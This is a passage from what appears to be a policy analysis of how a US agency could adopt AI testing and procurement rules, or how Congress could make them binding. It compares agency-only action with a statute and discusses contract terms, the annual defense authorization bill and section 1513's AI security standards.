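| Publication and notice to Congress | Yes, voluntarily | A duty that also covers unwelcome cases |
| Central review | No, but OMB or the president can order it | Protection from a new president |
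| Effect at other agencies | Only for its own purchases | One rule for all agencies |
| GAO audit | No, but Congress can request one | A regular audit |
| Unwaivable core, ban on deviations | Not securely | Limits that bind the agency head |

An agency that acts alone should put the terms into its contracts as well as its policy manual. Rescinding the policy would then affect only future contracts, because signed contracts keep their terms unless the parties agree to change them.

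The defense authorization bill is the most likely route to a statute, because Congress passes one every year and has used it to set government-wide purchasing rules such as Section 889. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its version for fiscal year 2027 and the Senate committee had approved another.

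Congress could start with section 1513 of the previous year's act, which requires the Pentagon to write security standards for AI and apply them to contractors through the DFARS or similar action. Congress could add testing duties and a waiver clause to those standards. They would cover only defense contractors, and the section requires the Pentagon to weigh security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Hegseth's January strategy put the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment", so the department would probably ask for a looser clause than this one.
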